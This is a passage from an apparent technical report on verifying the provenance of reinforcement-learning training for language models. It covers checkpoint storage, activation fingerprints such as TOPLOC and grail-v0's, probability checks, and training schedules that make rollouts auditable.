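The entries and rollouts take little space. Hu and colleagues' run of 6,000 updates used an estimated 768,000 rollouts, as calculated earlier. If each rollout has 10,000 tokens, and each token takes four bytes for its identity and four for its probability, the total is about 61 gigabytes. Storing an equal number of discarded rollouts would double that.

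Weights take far more storage. A model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 64 gigabytes per version, so 6,000 versions take 384 terabytes. These saved weights are enough to check rollouts, but replaying updates requires the full training state. With the Adam optimiser, that state usually includes a 32-bit copy of each weight and two 32-bit running averages, or 12 bytes per parameter. One full state then takes 384 gigabytes, and 6,000 take 2.3 petabytes.

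Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that 16-bit copies of a 405-billion-parameter model for 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, which they consider modest for a cluster training a model that large. They propose keeping a rolling window of recent versions. For asynchronous training, the window has to reach back at least to the version that generated the oldest data in use. If the verifier checks rollouts during the run, a 32-billion-parameter run with a staleness limit of 8 needs nine versions, or 576 gigabytes in 16-bit form.

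For an audit after training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see two options, keeping every version or regenerating the missing ones from sparser checkpoints. Saving the full state every 50 updates of the 6,000-update run produces 120 checkpoints, which take up 46 terabytes. To recover version 1,030, the verifier loads version 1,000 and replays 30 updates. The rollouts are already in the record, so the verifier repeats only the learner's work. In AReaL, where three-quarters of the processors generate answers, this avoids most of the processor time used in the original run.

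Auditing whole intervals is better than auditing scattered versions. Recovering 60 random versions one at a time takes about 1,470 updates on average, nearly a quarter of the learner's work. Replaying one interval takes 50 updates, less than 1 per cent of the learner's work, and produces every version in the interval. But the first few updates after a checkpoint use rollouts from versions before it. For example, the updates that start from versions 1,000 to 1,007 may use data from as far back as version 992, so the verifier also has to replay part of the previous interval.

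Liu and Sharma give a formula for choosing the interval. If saving a state costs γ, replaying an update costs ε, and a verifier checks each update with probability p, then saving every N updates costs

γ/N + ½ · p · ε · (N − 1)

per update. The first term is the cost of saving and the second is the average cost of replaying from the last saved state. The total is lowest when N is about √(2γ/(pε)). If saving a state costs half as much as an update and p is 1 per cent, the best interval is 10 updates. The formula counts the time spent on saving but not the disk space, so a developer who is short of space would choose a longer interval.

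In OVIG, Su and colleagues calculate that saving a checkpoint every 2,000 updates instead of every update would cut storage for a million-update run from 90.60 tebibytes to 46.48 gibibytes. The absolute figures are small because they trained only about 25 million weights, with an optimiser that keeps no state between updates. In their tests, no targeted attack got past the gradient comparison even at that interval, whereas all of the attacks on a language model got past the older weight-distance test. But reinforcement-learning runs often have far fewer updates. In a run of 6,000, each audit of a 2,000-update interval would repeat a third of the learner's work.

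Regeneration also has to be exact. The record contains only a hash for each version between checkpoints, and a hash can't show whether two sets of weights are nearly equal. If the replay rounds even one number differently, the hashes won't match, and the verifier can't tell whether the difference is harmless or the record is false. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore require the prover to commit to the seeds, numerical precision, order of additions, data loader state and optimiser state.

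A third option is for the prover to keep patches that list only the 16-bit weights that changed between versions, with their new values. The system in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* sends such patches to actors to save bandwidth. For a seven-billion-parameter model, a patch averaged 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a full copy. Applying a patch overwrites values without arithmetic, so a long series of patches reproduces each version exactly.

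At the same ratio of about 130 to 1, a patch for a 32-billion-parameter model takes about half a gigabyte, so 6,000 patches take 3 terabytes. The table compares the options for that run.

| What the prover keeps | Storage | Checking a rollout | Replaying an update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit copy of every version | 384 TB | Immediately | Not possible |
| Full state of every version | 2,304 TB | Immediately | Immediately |
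| Full state every 50 updates | 46 TB | After replaying up to 49 updates, exactly | After replaying up to 49 updates |
| Full state every 50 updates, plus 16-bit patches | 49 TB | After applying up to 49 patches | After replaying up to 49 updates |

Patches can't replace the full states, because they leave out the 32-bit weights and the optimiser's averages. But with patches and occasional full states, the verifier can check a rollout from any version without replaying training, even if the rollout is from before the last checkpoint. If a replay isn't exact, the verifier can also measure how far the replayed weights are from the patched 16-bit version, whereas a hash would only show that they differ.

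The saving depends on the training method. The tests covered models with up to seven billion parameters, trained with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of about 0.000003. Higher learning rates change more of the 16-bit weights, although rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable in the same experiments. If the ratio also held for a model with 405 billion parameters, patches for 100 steps would take about 620 gigabytes instead of 81 terabytes.

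## How can a verifier test whether the named version generated a rollout?

A provenance record names the policy version behind each rollout, and saved weights let a verifier load that version. The verifier then needs a way to test whether that version generated the rollout. Two systems, INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0, have used such tests during live training. In both, strangers generated the rollouts on their own computers, so the organisers had to check that these workers used the right weights.

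### INTELLECT-2's checks

For the INTELLECT-2 run in May 2025, Prime Intellect kept the learner and the validators on machines it trusted, while outside workers ran the actors. Jaghouar and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The learner broadcasts each new version of the weights in pieces, along with a hash of the complete file. The worker reassembles the file, hashes it, and discards it if the hashes differ.
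2. The worker asks a step counter which training step still needs rollouts.
3. The worker calculates a seed, which is its own address times the step number, plus the number of files it has already submitted for that step. The seed selects the problems, so the worker can't pick easy ones or ones it has already solved.
4. The worker generates answers and, every 32 tokens, records a fingerprint of the model's internal activations. The fingerprinting method is called TOPLOC.
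5. A validator repeats the selection of problems and checks the fingerprints and the token probabilities. If a file fails, the worker pays a penalty and loses its place in the run.

Workers had a reason to skip the first step, because the 62-gigabyte broadcast took 14 minutes on average. Fingerprinting slowed generation by only about 1 per cent.

Validation is much faster than generation because a model can process a finished answer in a single pass instead of one token at a time. Jaghouar and colleagues say it can be up to 100 times faster. Their validators also checked only a random sample of the files, and usually finished within a minute.

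The seed determines the problems but not the tokens, so a validator can't regenerate an answer and compare it word for word. The system depends on fingerprints and probabilities instead.

### How TOPLOC compares activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes before choosing a token. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses those of the final layer, which has 4,096 per token in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. For every 32 tokens, it keeps only the 128 largest activations, because rounding errors affect small ones more. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial that takes up 258 bytes, whereas storing every activation would take 262 kilobytes.

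The usual 16-bit format writes a number as

±(1 + m/128) · 2^e,

where m is a whole number from 0 to 127. The validator recomputes the activations and counts how many of the 128 have a different exponent e. For the rest, it calculates the mean and median differences in m. The table compares the limits with the results of tests on several models.

| Comparison | Different exponents, out of 128 | Mean difference in m | Median difference in m |
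| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit for acceptance | 38 | 10 | 8 |
| Same model on different chips or software, largest error | 28 | 6.3 | 4 |
| Same model with an altered prompt, smallest error | 67 | – | – |
| Different model, smallest error | 125 | – | – |

The limits separate honest workers from those who use another model or prompt, with a wide margin on both sides, but they are loose enough to let small changes through. A difference of 10 in m is 4 to 8 per cent of the number itself, so a model whose largest activations were all wrong by 4 per cent would probably still pass. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that "slight gradient updates" are much harder to detect than a change of model.

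### grail-v0 and its 148 bits

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a system that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems in windows of about six minutes, each ending with a new checkpoint. Validators checked a window's rollouts during the next window, while the learner was training on them. A false rollout could therefore influence one window of training before validators banned the worker that submitted it.

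Its fingerprint takes four bytes per token:

1. The worker takes the 32 largest activations.
2. It converts each to a whole number from −15 to 15, using a logarithmic scale.
3. It multiplies each of these by a coefficient between −127 and 127, derived from shared randomness, and adds up the products.

The validator challenges 16 positions in the answer and recomputes the sum at each one. It allows a difference of 50 at the start of an answer and more for later tokens, because rounding errors build up.

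Templar Research claims about 148 bits of security, meaning that a forger succeeds once in 2^148 attempts. The largest possible sum is 32 × 15 × 127 = 60,960, so there are 121,921 possible sums from −60,960 to 60,960. With a tolerance of 100, the validator accepts 201 of them. The chance of guessing all 16 sums is

(201 / 121,921)^16 ≈ 2^−148.

This assumes that a forger can only guess, and it overstates the security by treating every sum as equally likely. Sums near zero are much more common, because positive and negative products tend to cancel. A forger who always submitted zero would be within the tolerance at least 1.3 per cent of the time. This reduces the security to about 100 bits, which is still far more than anyone could break.

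The assumption about guessing matters more, because a worker who missed the latest download still has the previous checkpoint and can use it to calculate sums that may be very close to the right ones. The figure of 148 bits doesn't apply to this worker. When one activation moves to the next whole number on the scale, the sum changes by 64 on average, so the tolerance covers roughly one such move. Whether a nearby checkpoint passes depends on how many activations move compared with how many move through ordinary rounding.

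### Checking probabilities as well

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that activation fingerprints alone don't prove that the named version sampled the tokens, because a worker can generate an answer with any model and then run the named version over it to get the fingerprints.

Templar Research saw workers exploit this. Some generated answers with a smaller model and used the right model only for the fingerprints. Others edited the first few tokens of an answer to reveal the solution, and answers became much shorter because the model no longer had to work it out.

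Both systems therefore also check the probability that the named version assigns to each token. INTELLECT-2's validators look for an unusual cluster of probabilities near zero, which suggests that a weaker model chose some of the tokens. They also require each answer to reach the maximum length or finish with an end-of-sequence token whose probability is above 0.1, so that workers can't save effort by stopping early.

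In grail-v0, validators use the 10th percentile of the probabilities, and sometimes the median. They check the opening tokens separately because an edit there would barely change the figure for the whole answer. Honest answers occasionally fail these tests, so validators ban a worker only if a significant share of its sampled answers fail. If a fingerprint check fails, they ban the worker immediately for about two hours.

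The validators in grail-v0 also recalculate the rewards. For INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues mention only a check that reported rewards lie within set bounds.

### How much one update changes

These checks were built to catch other models, altered prompts and edited answers. In asynchronous training, a verifier may also need to tell version 100 from version 101 of the same model. Hashes of the weights distinguish the two versions but don't show which one generated a given text, so the verifier has to look for differences in how the versions behave.

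One update changes few of the weights in the actors' 16-bit copy, which is why weight patches are small. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the weights before and after each transfer to the actors. In a model with 30 billion parameters, about 0.6 per cent of the 16-bit weights changed, or roughly 180 million, compared with over 99 per cent in the learner's 32-bit copy. The 16-bit changes were spread throughout the model, with at least one in more than 94 per cent of its weight matrices.

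Only 0.07 per cent of 8-bit weights changed, so neighbouring versions would be even harder to tell apart if the actors ran 8-bit copies. Model size mattered less than number format, with at least 98 per cent of 16-bit weights staying the same in models from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

Several updates together also change few weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that over 98 per cent of 16-bit weights were identical in versions up to eight updates apart. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that whole runs of reinforcement learning left between 36 and 92 per cent of weights unchanged, compared with typically 0.6 to 18.8 per cent for supervised fine-tuning.

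A rough calculation shows what this means for activations. When a 16-bit weight changes, it usually moves to a neighbouring value, which is 0.4 to 0.8 per cent away. If 0.6 per cent of a layer's weights change by 0.6 per cent each, in random directions, the layer's output changes by about

√0.006 × 0.6% ≈ 0.05%.

Real updates aren't random, because they are computed to make certain answers more or less likely, and their effects build up over many layers. But TOPLOC's limit on the mean difference allows errors about a hundred times as large, so TOPLOC would probably accept a rollout from version 100 labeled as version 101.

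The deployed systems make several updates before publishing new weights, which helps a verifier only a little. INTELLECT-2 made eight updates between versions, but its learning rate was 0.0000003, a tenth of the rate in the main sparsity experiments of *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. With the Adam optimiser, an update typically moves a weight by about the learning rate, so eight INTELLECT-2 updates would move a weight less than one update in those experiments. grail-v0 made about 320 updates in 100 windows, or roughly three between checkpoints.

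### Finding the difference beneath the noise

A more sensitive test has to allow for numerical noise. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the token probabilities that generation and training software calculated from identical weights. The average difference was small, but a few tokens differed by as much as 1.0, which means that one program gave them a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. A verifier who judged a rollout by its single largest difference would therefore reject rollouts that the named version did generate.

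Averaging many measurements works better. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting when a company has changed a model it offers online without announcing it. The method sends the single letter "x" several times and records the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Individual readings fluctuate because the server processes other requests at the same time, but their averages are stable. By comparing averages of ten readings, the method could detect a single supervised fine-tuning update on one example, with a learning rate of 0.000001 and 16-bit weights.

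This is the closest evidence that neighbouring versions can be told apart, but the conditions were easier than in an audit. The original and altered models ran on the same kind of hardware and software, and the testers could repeat their question as often as they liked, whereas a rollout provides only one reading for each token. A validator could send "x" to a worker after every download, but the worker could answer with the new version and keep generating rollouts with the old one.

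With a finished rollout, the verifier can average over tokens instead. Let x_t be the log-probability that the actor recorded for token t. The verifier recalculates it as a_t with version 100 and b_t with version 101, then adds up

Σ [(x_t − b_t)² − (x_t − a_t)²].

A positive sum favours version 100 and a negative one favours version 101. Let d be the typical difference between a_t and b_t, and σ the typical noise in x_t. If the noise is independent from token to token, the sum over n tokens averages nd² in size, with a standard deviation of about 2σd√n. For the average to be three standard deviations from zero, which gives the wrong answer about once in 700 tests, the verifier needs

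n = 36 · (σ/d)²

tokens. That is 36 tokens if the noise is as large as the difference between versions, 3,600 if it is ten times as large, and 360,000 if it is a hundred times as large. A 10,000-token answer is enough if the noise is up to about 17 times as large.

The calculation fails if the noise isn't random. If the mismatch between the generation and training software always favours the same kinds of tokens as the latest update did, checking more tokens won't remove the error. The verifier would first have to measure the mismatch on rollouts from a known version.

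### Forged probabilities and fixed seeds

The test also relies on probabilities that the actor recorded. An actor with both versions can write an answer with version 100 and record version 101's probabilities for it, which leaves the tokens as the only evidence. If the verifier doesn't know the random numbers used to sample them, it can only compare how likely the text is under each version. Reaching the same error rate then takes 36/d² tokens, where d is the typical difference between the two versions' log-probabilities. If d is 0.01, that is 360,000 tokens, or 36 answers of 10,000 tokens each.

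A verifier can learn much more from the tokens if it knows the random numbers used to sample them. Karvonen and colleagues propose fixing the seed for every token choice in advance. The generation software adds random noise to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same weights and seed can add the same noise and check whether it would have picked the same token. In their tests, over 98 per cent of tokens matched, and where they didn't, the verifier measured how far the recorded token's total fell below the highest.

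This method detected a model with 4-bit weights within 300 tokens and needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a cache stored at 8 bits. Both changes are probably much larger than one reinforcement-learning update. Karvonen and colleagues also report that TOPLOC's single threshold misses small deviations such as lower-precision weights, which is another reason to doubt that TOPLOC could distinguish neighbouring versions.

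For a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, differences between the verifier's and provider's chips hid a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, at least with the basic scoring method. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, it could detect the change within a few thousand tokens.

If both sides also use deterministic software, tokens from the named version match exactly, so a single mismatch shows that the label is false. Suppose the step from version 100 to version 101 changes one token choice in 1,000. A 10,000-token answer generated by one version but labeled as the other would contain about ten mismatches, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 22,000.

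Weight updates in the middle of an answer are harder to check. Suppose the record attributes the first 300 tokens to version 20 and the rest to version 21. A statistical test that needs 3,600 tokens can't confirm the first label or the exact point of the switch. A prover who falsely moved the switch from token 300 to token 301 would mislabel only one token. An exact replay would reveal this only if the two versions chose different tokens at that point.

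### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a test of these methods on consecutive versions from a reinforcement-learning run. The experiment would be fairly simple:

1. Save the 16-bit weights after every update for a short stretch of a real run, such as versions 100 to 116. Do this early and late in training, and with several learning rates.
2. Generate answers to the same prompts with each version, on at least two kinds of chip. Store both kinds of fingerprint, the token probabilities and the seeds.
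3. Check each answer against its true version and against versions 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates away.
4. Set each test's threshold so that it rejects 1 per cent of honest answers, then measure how many false labels it catches as the number of tokens grows.
5. Repeat the tests with a forger who writes with one version and calculates the fingerprints and probabilities with another.

The prompts should include some unrelated to each update and some from the batch used for it, since the update was meant to change the answers to the latter. TinyChange, a benchmark by Chauvin and colleagues, is a useful example to follow. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five language models, including some made by fine-tuning for 1 to 512 steps, but none made by reinforcement learning.

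An occasional mislabeled rollout probably matters little, because if no test can tell it from version 101's, it should have almost the same effect on training. But a prover who can mislabel versions without detection regains the freedom, described earlier, to generate an answer with each recent version and keep the one it prefers.

Small differences between policies can also add up over many updates. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model for 40 steps and measured how far it ended up from a model trained on-policy. Without any correction, generating rollouts at lower precision produced a difference 13 times the level of ordinary numerical noise. Generating them with an outdated policy produced a difference 345 times that level, and test accuracy fell to 0.2 per cent, compared with 46.5 per cent for on-policy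 training.

### When the verifier doubts the trainer

INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0 are designed for a trusted trainer and untrusted workers. A regulator does not trust the trainer, who controls the weights, the rollouts and the log.

The trainer also has different reasons to cheat than a worker does. A worker usually cheats to save computation, for instance by using a smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that producing valid fingerprints still requires running the right model, which removes much of the saving. A developer who wants to hide where its data came from isn't trying to save computation, so having to run the named version over outside text won't deter it.

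| Check | If the verifier trusts the trainer | If the verifier doubts the trainer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of the weights | Shows that a worker downloaded the right file | Still useful if the trainer committed to the hash before the rollout, and the version belongs to a chain of updates that passes replay |
| Step counter | Tells workers which rollouts to generate | Only the trainer's word; the order of the commitments has to replace it |
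| Seed for selecting problems | Stops workers from picking problems | Still useful if the verifier supplies part of the seed |
| Activation fingerprint | Shows that a worker ran the right model over the text | Shows only that the text and the fingerprint are consistent |
| Token probabilities | Expose weaker models and edited openings | Still useful if the verifier recalculates them, but the trainer can choose text that passes |
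| Regenerating tokens from a seed | Ties the tokens to the version | Still does so if the trainer can't choose the seed |
| Random spot checks | Deter workers | Still useful if the verifier makes the selection after the trainer has committed to the rollouts |

INTELLECT-2's seed formula shows why the verifier has to supply some of the randomness. The seed depends on the worker's address. A worker has one address, but a dishonest trainer could register 1,000, see which problems each would receive, and use the addresses whose problems it liked.

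A trainer can also get past the probability checks by collecting, say, 100 answers from another model and keeping those whose 10th percentile looks normal for the named version. A verifier would catch this by regenerating the answers from a seed, because the named version would almost certainly produce different text.

The verifier also needs to check the weights, because a dishonest trainer's hash may belong to a model that was never part of the run. The update chains described earlier guard against such a trainer. Liu and Sharma assume the trainer controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage. Su and colleagues tie the chain of saved states to the declared initial model at one end and the delivered model at the other.

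A verifier also needs to check how the trainer selected its data. grail-v0's workers produced three to four times as many rollouts as the learner could use, so the trainer kept only the highest-ranked groups. The workers had no reason to object to this selection, but a regulator would have to repeat the ranking, including the rollouts the trainer rejected.

INTELLECT-2's tests had to allow for differences between the many kinds of hardware its volunteers used. A regulator could require an exact match from a developer that owns its machines, because that developer can run every actor on the same chips and software and give the verifier an identical set.

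## Can the pipeline be made easier to check, and what does that cost?

A verifier has less to test if the training schedule already determines which model version generated each rollout. Most asynchronous systems only limit staleness, which leaves an enormous number of possible histories for every batch. Stricter schedules remove these extra histories but usually slow training.

### What a staleness limit leaves open

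With a staleness limit of K, a rollout that the learner uses at version n can come from any version from n − K to n, so it has K + 1 possible sources. A batch of B rollouts then has

(K + 1)^B

possible histories. For a limit of 8 and 128 rollouts, that is 9^128, or about 10^122. Tightening the limit to 1 still leaves 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38.

Generating answers in groups reduces the number of possible histories. In the system that He and colleagues analyse, all the answers to one prompt come from the same version. If the 128 rollouts are 16 groups of eight, there are 9^16, or about 2 × 10^15, possible histories. Loading new weights in the middle of an answer increases the number. If the version can only rise, an answer of L tokens has (L + K)! / (L! K!) possible histories, where K is the limit. With 10,000 tokens and a limit of 8, a single answer has about 2.5 × 10^27.

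Version labels reduce the number of possible histories only if the verifier can test them, because a dishonest prover can write down any history. A test that can only place each rollout within one version of its label leaves up to 3^128 (about 10^61) possible histories for the batch. To leave only one, a test would have to distinguish neighbouring versions, and no experiment has yet shown whether this can be done.

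### Lockstep with less waiting

In lockstep training the count is one from the start, but half the system may be idle at any moment. Lu and Luo (2025), in *Periodic Asynchrony*, reduce the waiting without using any stale data. All actors load version t and start on a batch. The learner calculates a gradient for each rollout as soon as it is complete and adds it to a running total, but changes the weights only after the last rollout. The time per update falls from

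T_generate + T_train to about max(T_generate, T_train).

If generation takes 300 seconds and training takes 100, running them at the same time shortens an update from 400 seconds to 300. The speedup is largest, a factor of two, when both take the same time.

Lu and Luo measured roughly twice the throughput of their synchronous baseline. That baseline also gives generation and training separate processors, so each set is idle while the other works. The gain would probably be smaller over a system that uses all its processors for both jobs in turn, since such a system wastes less processor time. The next update still has to wait for the slowest answer.

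The order in which rollouts finish affects rounding, so to allow an exact replay, the prover has to either log that order or add the gradients in a fixed order. The loss also uses the previous iteration's weights, so a checkpoint has to include a copy of them even though the staleness is zero.

### A fixed lag

The learner can train on old data and still leave no doubt about its source if the lag is always the same. Let D_t be the batch for the update from version t to version t + 1. With a fixed lag of k,

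D_t = generate(θ_{t−k}, prompts_t, seeds_t),

θ_{t+1} = update(θ_t, D_t),

and the first few batches all come from version 0. With k = 2, version 0 generates D₀, D₁ and D₂. The first of these produces version 1, which generates D₃, and so on. The starting weights, prompts and seeds therefore determine the entire run, as they do in lockstep, and leave the prover no further choices.

In *Cleanba*, Huang, Weng and colleagues (2023) built a system with a lag of one because they had trouble reproducing results. They first tested an open-source version of IMPALA in which actors can load new weights partway through a fragment. With 80 actor threads and fragments of 240 steps, the weights changed 12 or 13 times per fragment on average. When they made the learner pause for one second after each update, the weights changed only once per fragment. The two setups had identical settings, but their learning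 curves differed noticeably across ten random seeds. The test covered only one game, but it shows that a transcript that records only the settings can leave out something that affects the result.

Their own system connects actor and learner through two queues, each with room for one item. The actor waits if the learner hasn't taken the last batch, and the learner waits if the actor hasn't taken the last weights. From the third iteration on, the learner always trains on data generated with the previous version of the weights. Slowing either side changes the running time but not the data.

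On Atari games, the lag had no visible effect on how much data IMPALA needed, but it made PPO need more, which offset the gain in speed. Huang and colleagues suspect that the two differed because PPO made 16 updates per batch and IMPALA made 4. With a lag of one batch, PPO's data was 16 to 31 updates old and IMPALA's was 4 to 7.

Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2020), in *High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL*, also use a lag of one, but calculate the gradient with the old weights and apply it to the new ones:

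θ_{j+1} = θ_j + η · g(θ_{j−1}).

As with A3C, replaying an update takes two versions, but here the verifier always knows which two.

Several actors in this system choose moves, and timing determines which actor handles each observation. To keep timing from affecting the game, the process that runs the game sends a random seed with each observation. The actor uses that seed to choose its move, so any actor would choose the same one. Runs with 1, 4, 8 and 16 actors all had the same average score, 0.82, although their speeds differed. Software for language models could likewise derive each token's seed from the rollout's number and the token's position. The calculation would also have to give the same result regardless of which other answers the processor was handling at the same time.

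The system was two to six times as fast as synchronous baselines. The speedup was about 1.5 times when game steps took similar amounts of time, and more than five times when step times varied widely.

### The slowest answer sets the lag

For language models, a fixed lag requires three things. The batch has to be settled before generation starts, so the learner can't replace a late answer with one that finished early. Actors can't load new weights while generating an answer, except at token positions declared in advance. Generation also has to be exactly repeatable.

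The first condition forces the learner to wait unless the lag is long enough for the slowest answer. If the longest answer takes 10 minutes and each update takes 30 seconds, as in the earlier example, the lag must be 20 updates to avoid waiting. Every answer is then 20 updates old when the learner uses it, even if it took only 10 seconds to generate. A system with a variable lag could use the short answers soon after they were generated.

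COPC's results suggest that training can cope with data this old, at least for small models. But with a lag of 20, actors might have to run up to 20 versions of the weights at once so that long answers can finish under the weights they started with. DORA already runs several versions, and Hu, Liu and colleagues put the overhead of managing them at 3.6 to 4.0 per cent of execution time. Nobody appears to have measured a long fixed lag with this kind of system.

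Prime Intellect documented a short pipeline for an earlier version of PRIME-RL. Policy n − k generated the rollouts for step n. The lag, k, was 2 by default to leave time for sending weights over the internet. The current software lets the lag vary.

### Keeping a variable lag in order

When actors and learner run freely, the lag depends on how busy the machines are. For systems like IMPALA, Liu and colleagues derive an average lag of

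nρ / (1 − nρ),

where n is the number of actors and ρ is one actor's output as a fraction of what the learner can process. In their football example, an actor produces 100 frames per second and the learner can process 4,000, so ρ is 0.025. The average lag is 1 with 20 actors, 9 with 36 and 39 with 39. A small change in hardware can therefore produce a very different history from the same settings.

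A staleness limit prevents the largest lags, and a rule about order further limits which finished groups the learner can accept. *LoongSage* (2026) describes open-source training software that numbers each group of answers when generation starts. Under one of its rules, windowed-fifo, the learner's buffer accepts a finished group only if its number is less than one batch ahead of the oldest group not yet accepted. With 64 groups per batch, the buffer can't accept group 200 while group 130 is unfinished. Anyone with the log can check that the rule was followed.

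Suppose 128 groups are in progress and the learner waits for the first 64. Without the rule, any 64 of them could form the first batch, which allows about 2 × 10^37 possible batches. The rule reduces this to 2^63, or about 9 × 10^18. The verifier still needs a log, but the prover has far fewer ways to select data and blame the network. The log must also include finished groups that are still waiting when the weights change, because the system returns them to their data source.

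The rule didn't slow training down. On 16 processors with a 30-billion-parameter model, the average step took 435 seconds with the rule, 455 without it, and 581 in a synchronous run. The rule also stops short answers from crowding out long ones, so developers have reason to use it apart from making the pipeline easier to check.

### Recording the order of events

A prover can instead let the system run freely and log every event whose timing affects the result: each start, change of weights, arrival and draw from the buffer. The verifier then repeats the run from the log:

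1. Load a checkpoint that contains the learner's state, the queue, every version still in use and all unfinished answers.
2. Read the next event in the log and carry it out, for example by generating tokens 301 to 800 with version 21.
3. Compare the result with the hash in the provenance record, then continue.

The replay can run at a different speed and on fewer machines than the original run, because it follows the order of events in the log and doesn't depend on their timing. The log is also small, at about 150 megabytes for 768,000 rollouts with four 50-byte events each.

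The log has to cover every source of randomness. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made a fully repeatable version of deep Q-learning, then varied one source of randomness at a time. Varying a single source could substantially change the trained program's performance. *LoongSage* has an optional mode that makes training exactly repeatable but slower, and it covers only the learner. No published system for language models appears to support a full replay of both the learner and the generator.

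The replay would still succeed if the prover had privately tried several schedules and logged the most convenient one. A fixed lag prevents this because it allows only one valid schedule.

The table compares the four arrangements. The speeds are relative to synchronous training and come from tests on different models and hardware, including the verl tests described below.

| Arrangement | What the verifier can derive without trusting the log | What the prover must store | Speed for language models |
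| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lockstep | The source of every rollout and, with exact generation, the whole run | Starting weights, prompts, seeds, rules and occasional full states | 1, or up to about 2 if generation and training overlap within an update |
| Fixed lag of k | The same | The same, plus the actor copies of the previous k versions with each full state | 1.2 to 1.4 with a lag of one |
| Bounded, variable lag | At most a range of versions for each rollout | A label for every rollout or span, and every version needed to test the labels | 1.3 to 2.7 |
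| Free asynchrony with an event log | Nothing about the order of events, but everything that follows from it | The event log, and unfinished answers with each full state | No loss from scheduling; exact repeatability costs extra |

### Would developers give up the speed?

Developers may be unwilling to accept a slower system for a verifier's benefit, though Hou and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most large-scale reinforcement learning for language models was still synchronous. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* reports that open-source software has converged on running generation and training at the same time on separate processors. But it surveyed 16 libraries designed for asynchronous training, so it can't show how many developers train this way.

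There is some evidence that fixed lags are becoming less common. The training software verl used to include a trainer with a lag of one step. According to verl's *One-step-off training*, by November 2026 the developers had moved that trainer to a separate collection tied to an older release, and they now direct users to a general asynchronous trainer.

The opposing view is that a fixed lag keeps most of the speed. verl's *Recipe* for the one-step trainer reports July 2025 tests on a seven-billion-parameter model. Training time fell from 19.3 hours to 15.6 with one software setup (1.24 times as fast) and from 18.4 to 13.1 with another (1.40 times as fast). In the first setup, the learner spent only 45 of every 520 seconds waiting for answers, so a longer lag could have saved at most another 9 per cent with the same division of processors.

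Larger clusters and longer answers favour a variable lag. verl's *Recipe* for fully asynchronous training reports tests of the same model on 128 processors, with answers of up to 28,000 tokens. The first column gives the proportion of stale rollouts allowed.

| Stale rollouts allowed | Time for 400 steps | Relative speed | Final accuracy on AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synchronous training | 40 h 48 min | 1 | 29.6% |
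| 0 | 25 h 53 min | 1.58 | 26.0% |
| 0.1 | 19 h 59 min | 2.04 | 29.8% |
| 0.3 | 17 h 20 min | 2.35 | 28.7% |
| 0.5 | 17 h 22 min | 2.35 | 30.9% |

The setting of zero still allows some lag. The actors generate enough answers for four rounds of training with one version of the weights, and the learner starts before they have all finished. The actors get new weights only after the fourth round. A verifier can therefore use the round number to identify which version generated each answer, but the prover still has to log which answers went into which round.

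This predictable schedule saved 14.9 hours, or 64 per cent of the 23.4 hours that the fastest settings saved. That is most of the time saved, but the run still took 49 per cent longer than it did with a variable lag. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a much smaller overhead, 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, for exactly repeatable training, so a developer with a large cluster would have good reason to object to the predictable schedule.

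The accuracy figures are inconclusive because they appear to come from single runs and don't follow a clear pattern. In DORA's tests, training with a fixed lag of one step reached a lower reward late in the run than synchronous training did.

A verifier could therefore start with the rules that have the fewest drawbacks. Collecting answers roughly in order had no drawback in *LoongSage*'s test, and DORA ran fast while finishing each answer under one model version. Together, these rules would give each answer a single version label and limit the prover's choice of batches. A fixed lag has greater drawbacks, but it is worth using when the verifier can't reliably test the labels.

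### When does old data stop being the model's own?

A fixed lag could be one update, 20 or several thousand. Once the lag is long enough, it is more natural to describe the data as a dataset that an earlier model wrote. The distinction matters for a limit like Shavit's on reinforcement learning.

Expert iteration lies between the two. In its simplest form for language models, the developer generates many answers, keeps those that score well, fine-tunes the model on them as if people had written them, and repeats the process with the new model. ReST (reinforced self-training), which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is similar, but it can train several times on one set of answers, with a stricter filter each time, before generating more.

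The arithmetic of the two approaches is almost the same. If R_i is 1 for an answer that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails, fine-tuning on the answers that pass moves the weights in the direction

Σ R_i ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x_i).

This is the policy-gradient formula with the reward in place of the advantage. In the first update of each round, the current policy wrote the answers, so the step is ordinary on-policy reinforcement learning without subtracting the average reward. Later updates in the round are off-policy, and fine-tuning normally leaves out the importance ratio. A verifier who replays the updates can't tell whether the developer thinks of them as reinforcement learning or supervised training.

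Lockstep training and expert iteration differ only in the size of each round. The table assumes 6,000 updates, 128 answers per update and one pass over the answers kept.

| Answers kept per round | Updates per round | Staleness at the last update of a round | Rounds in the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 (lockstep) | 1 | 0 | 6,000 |
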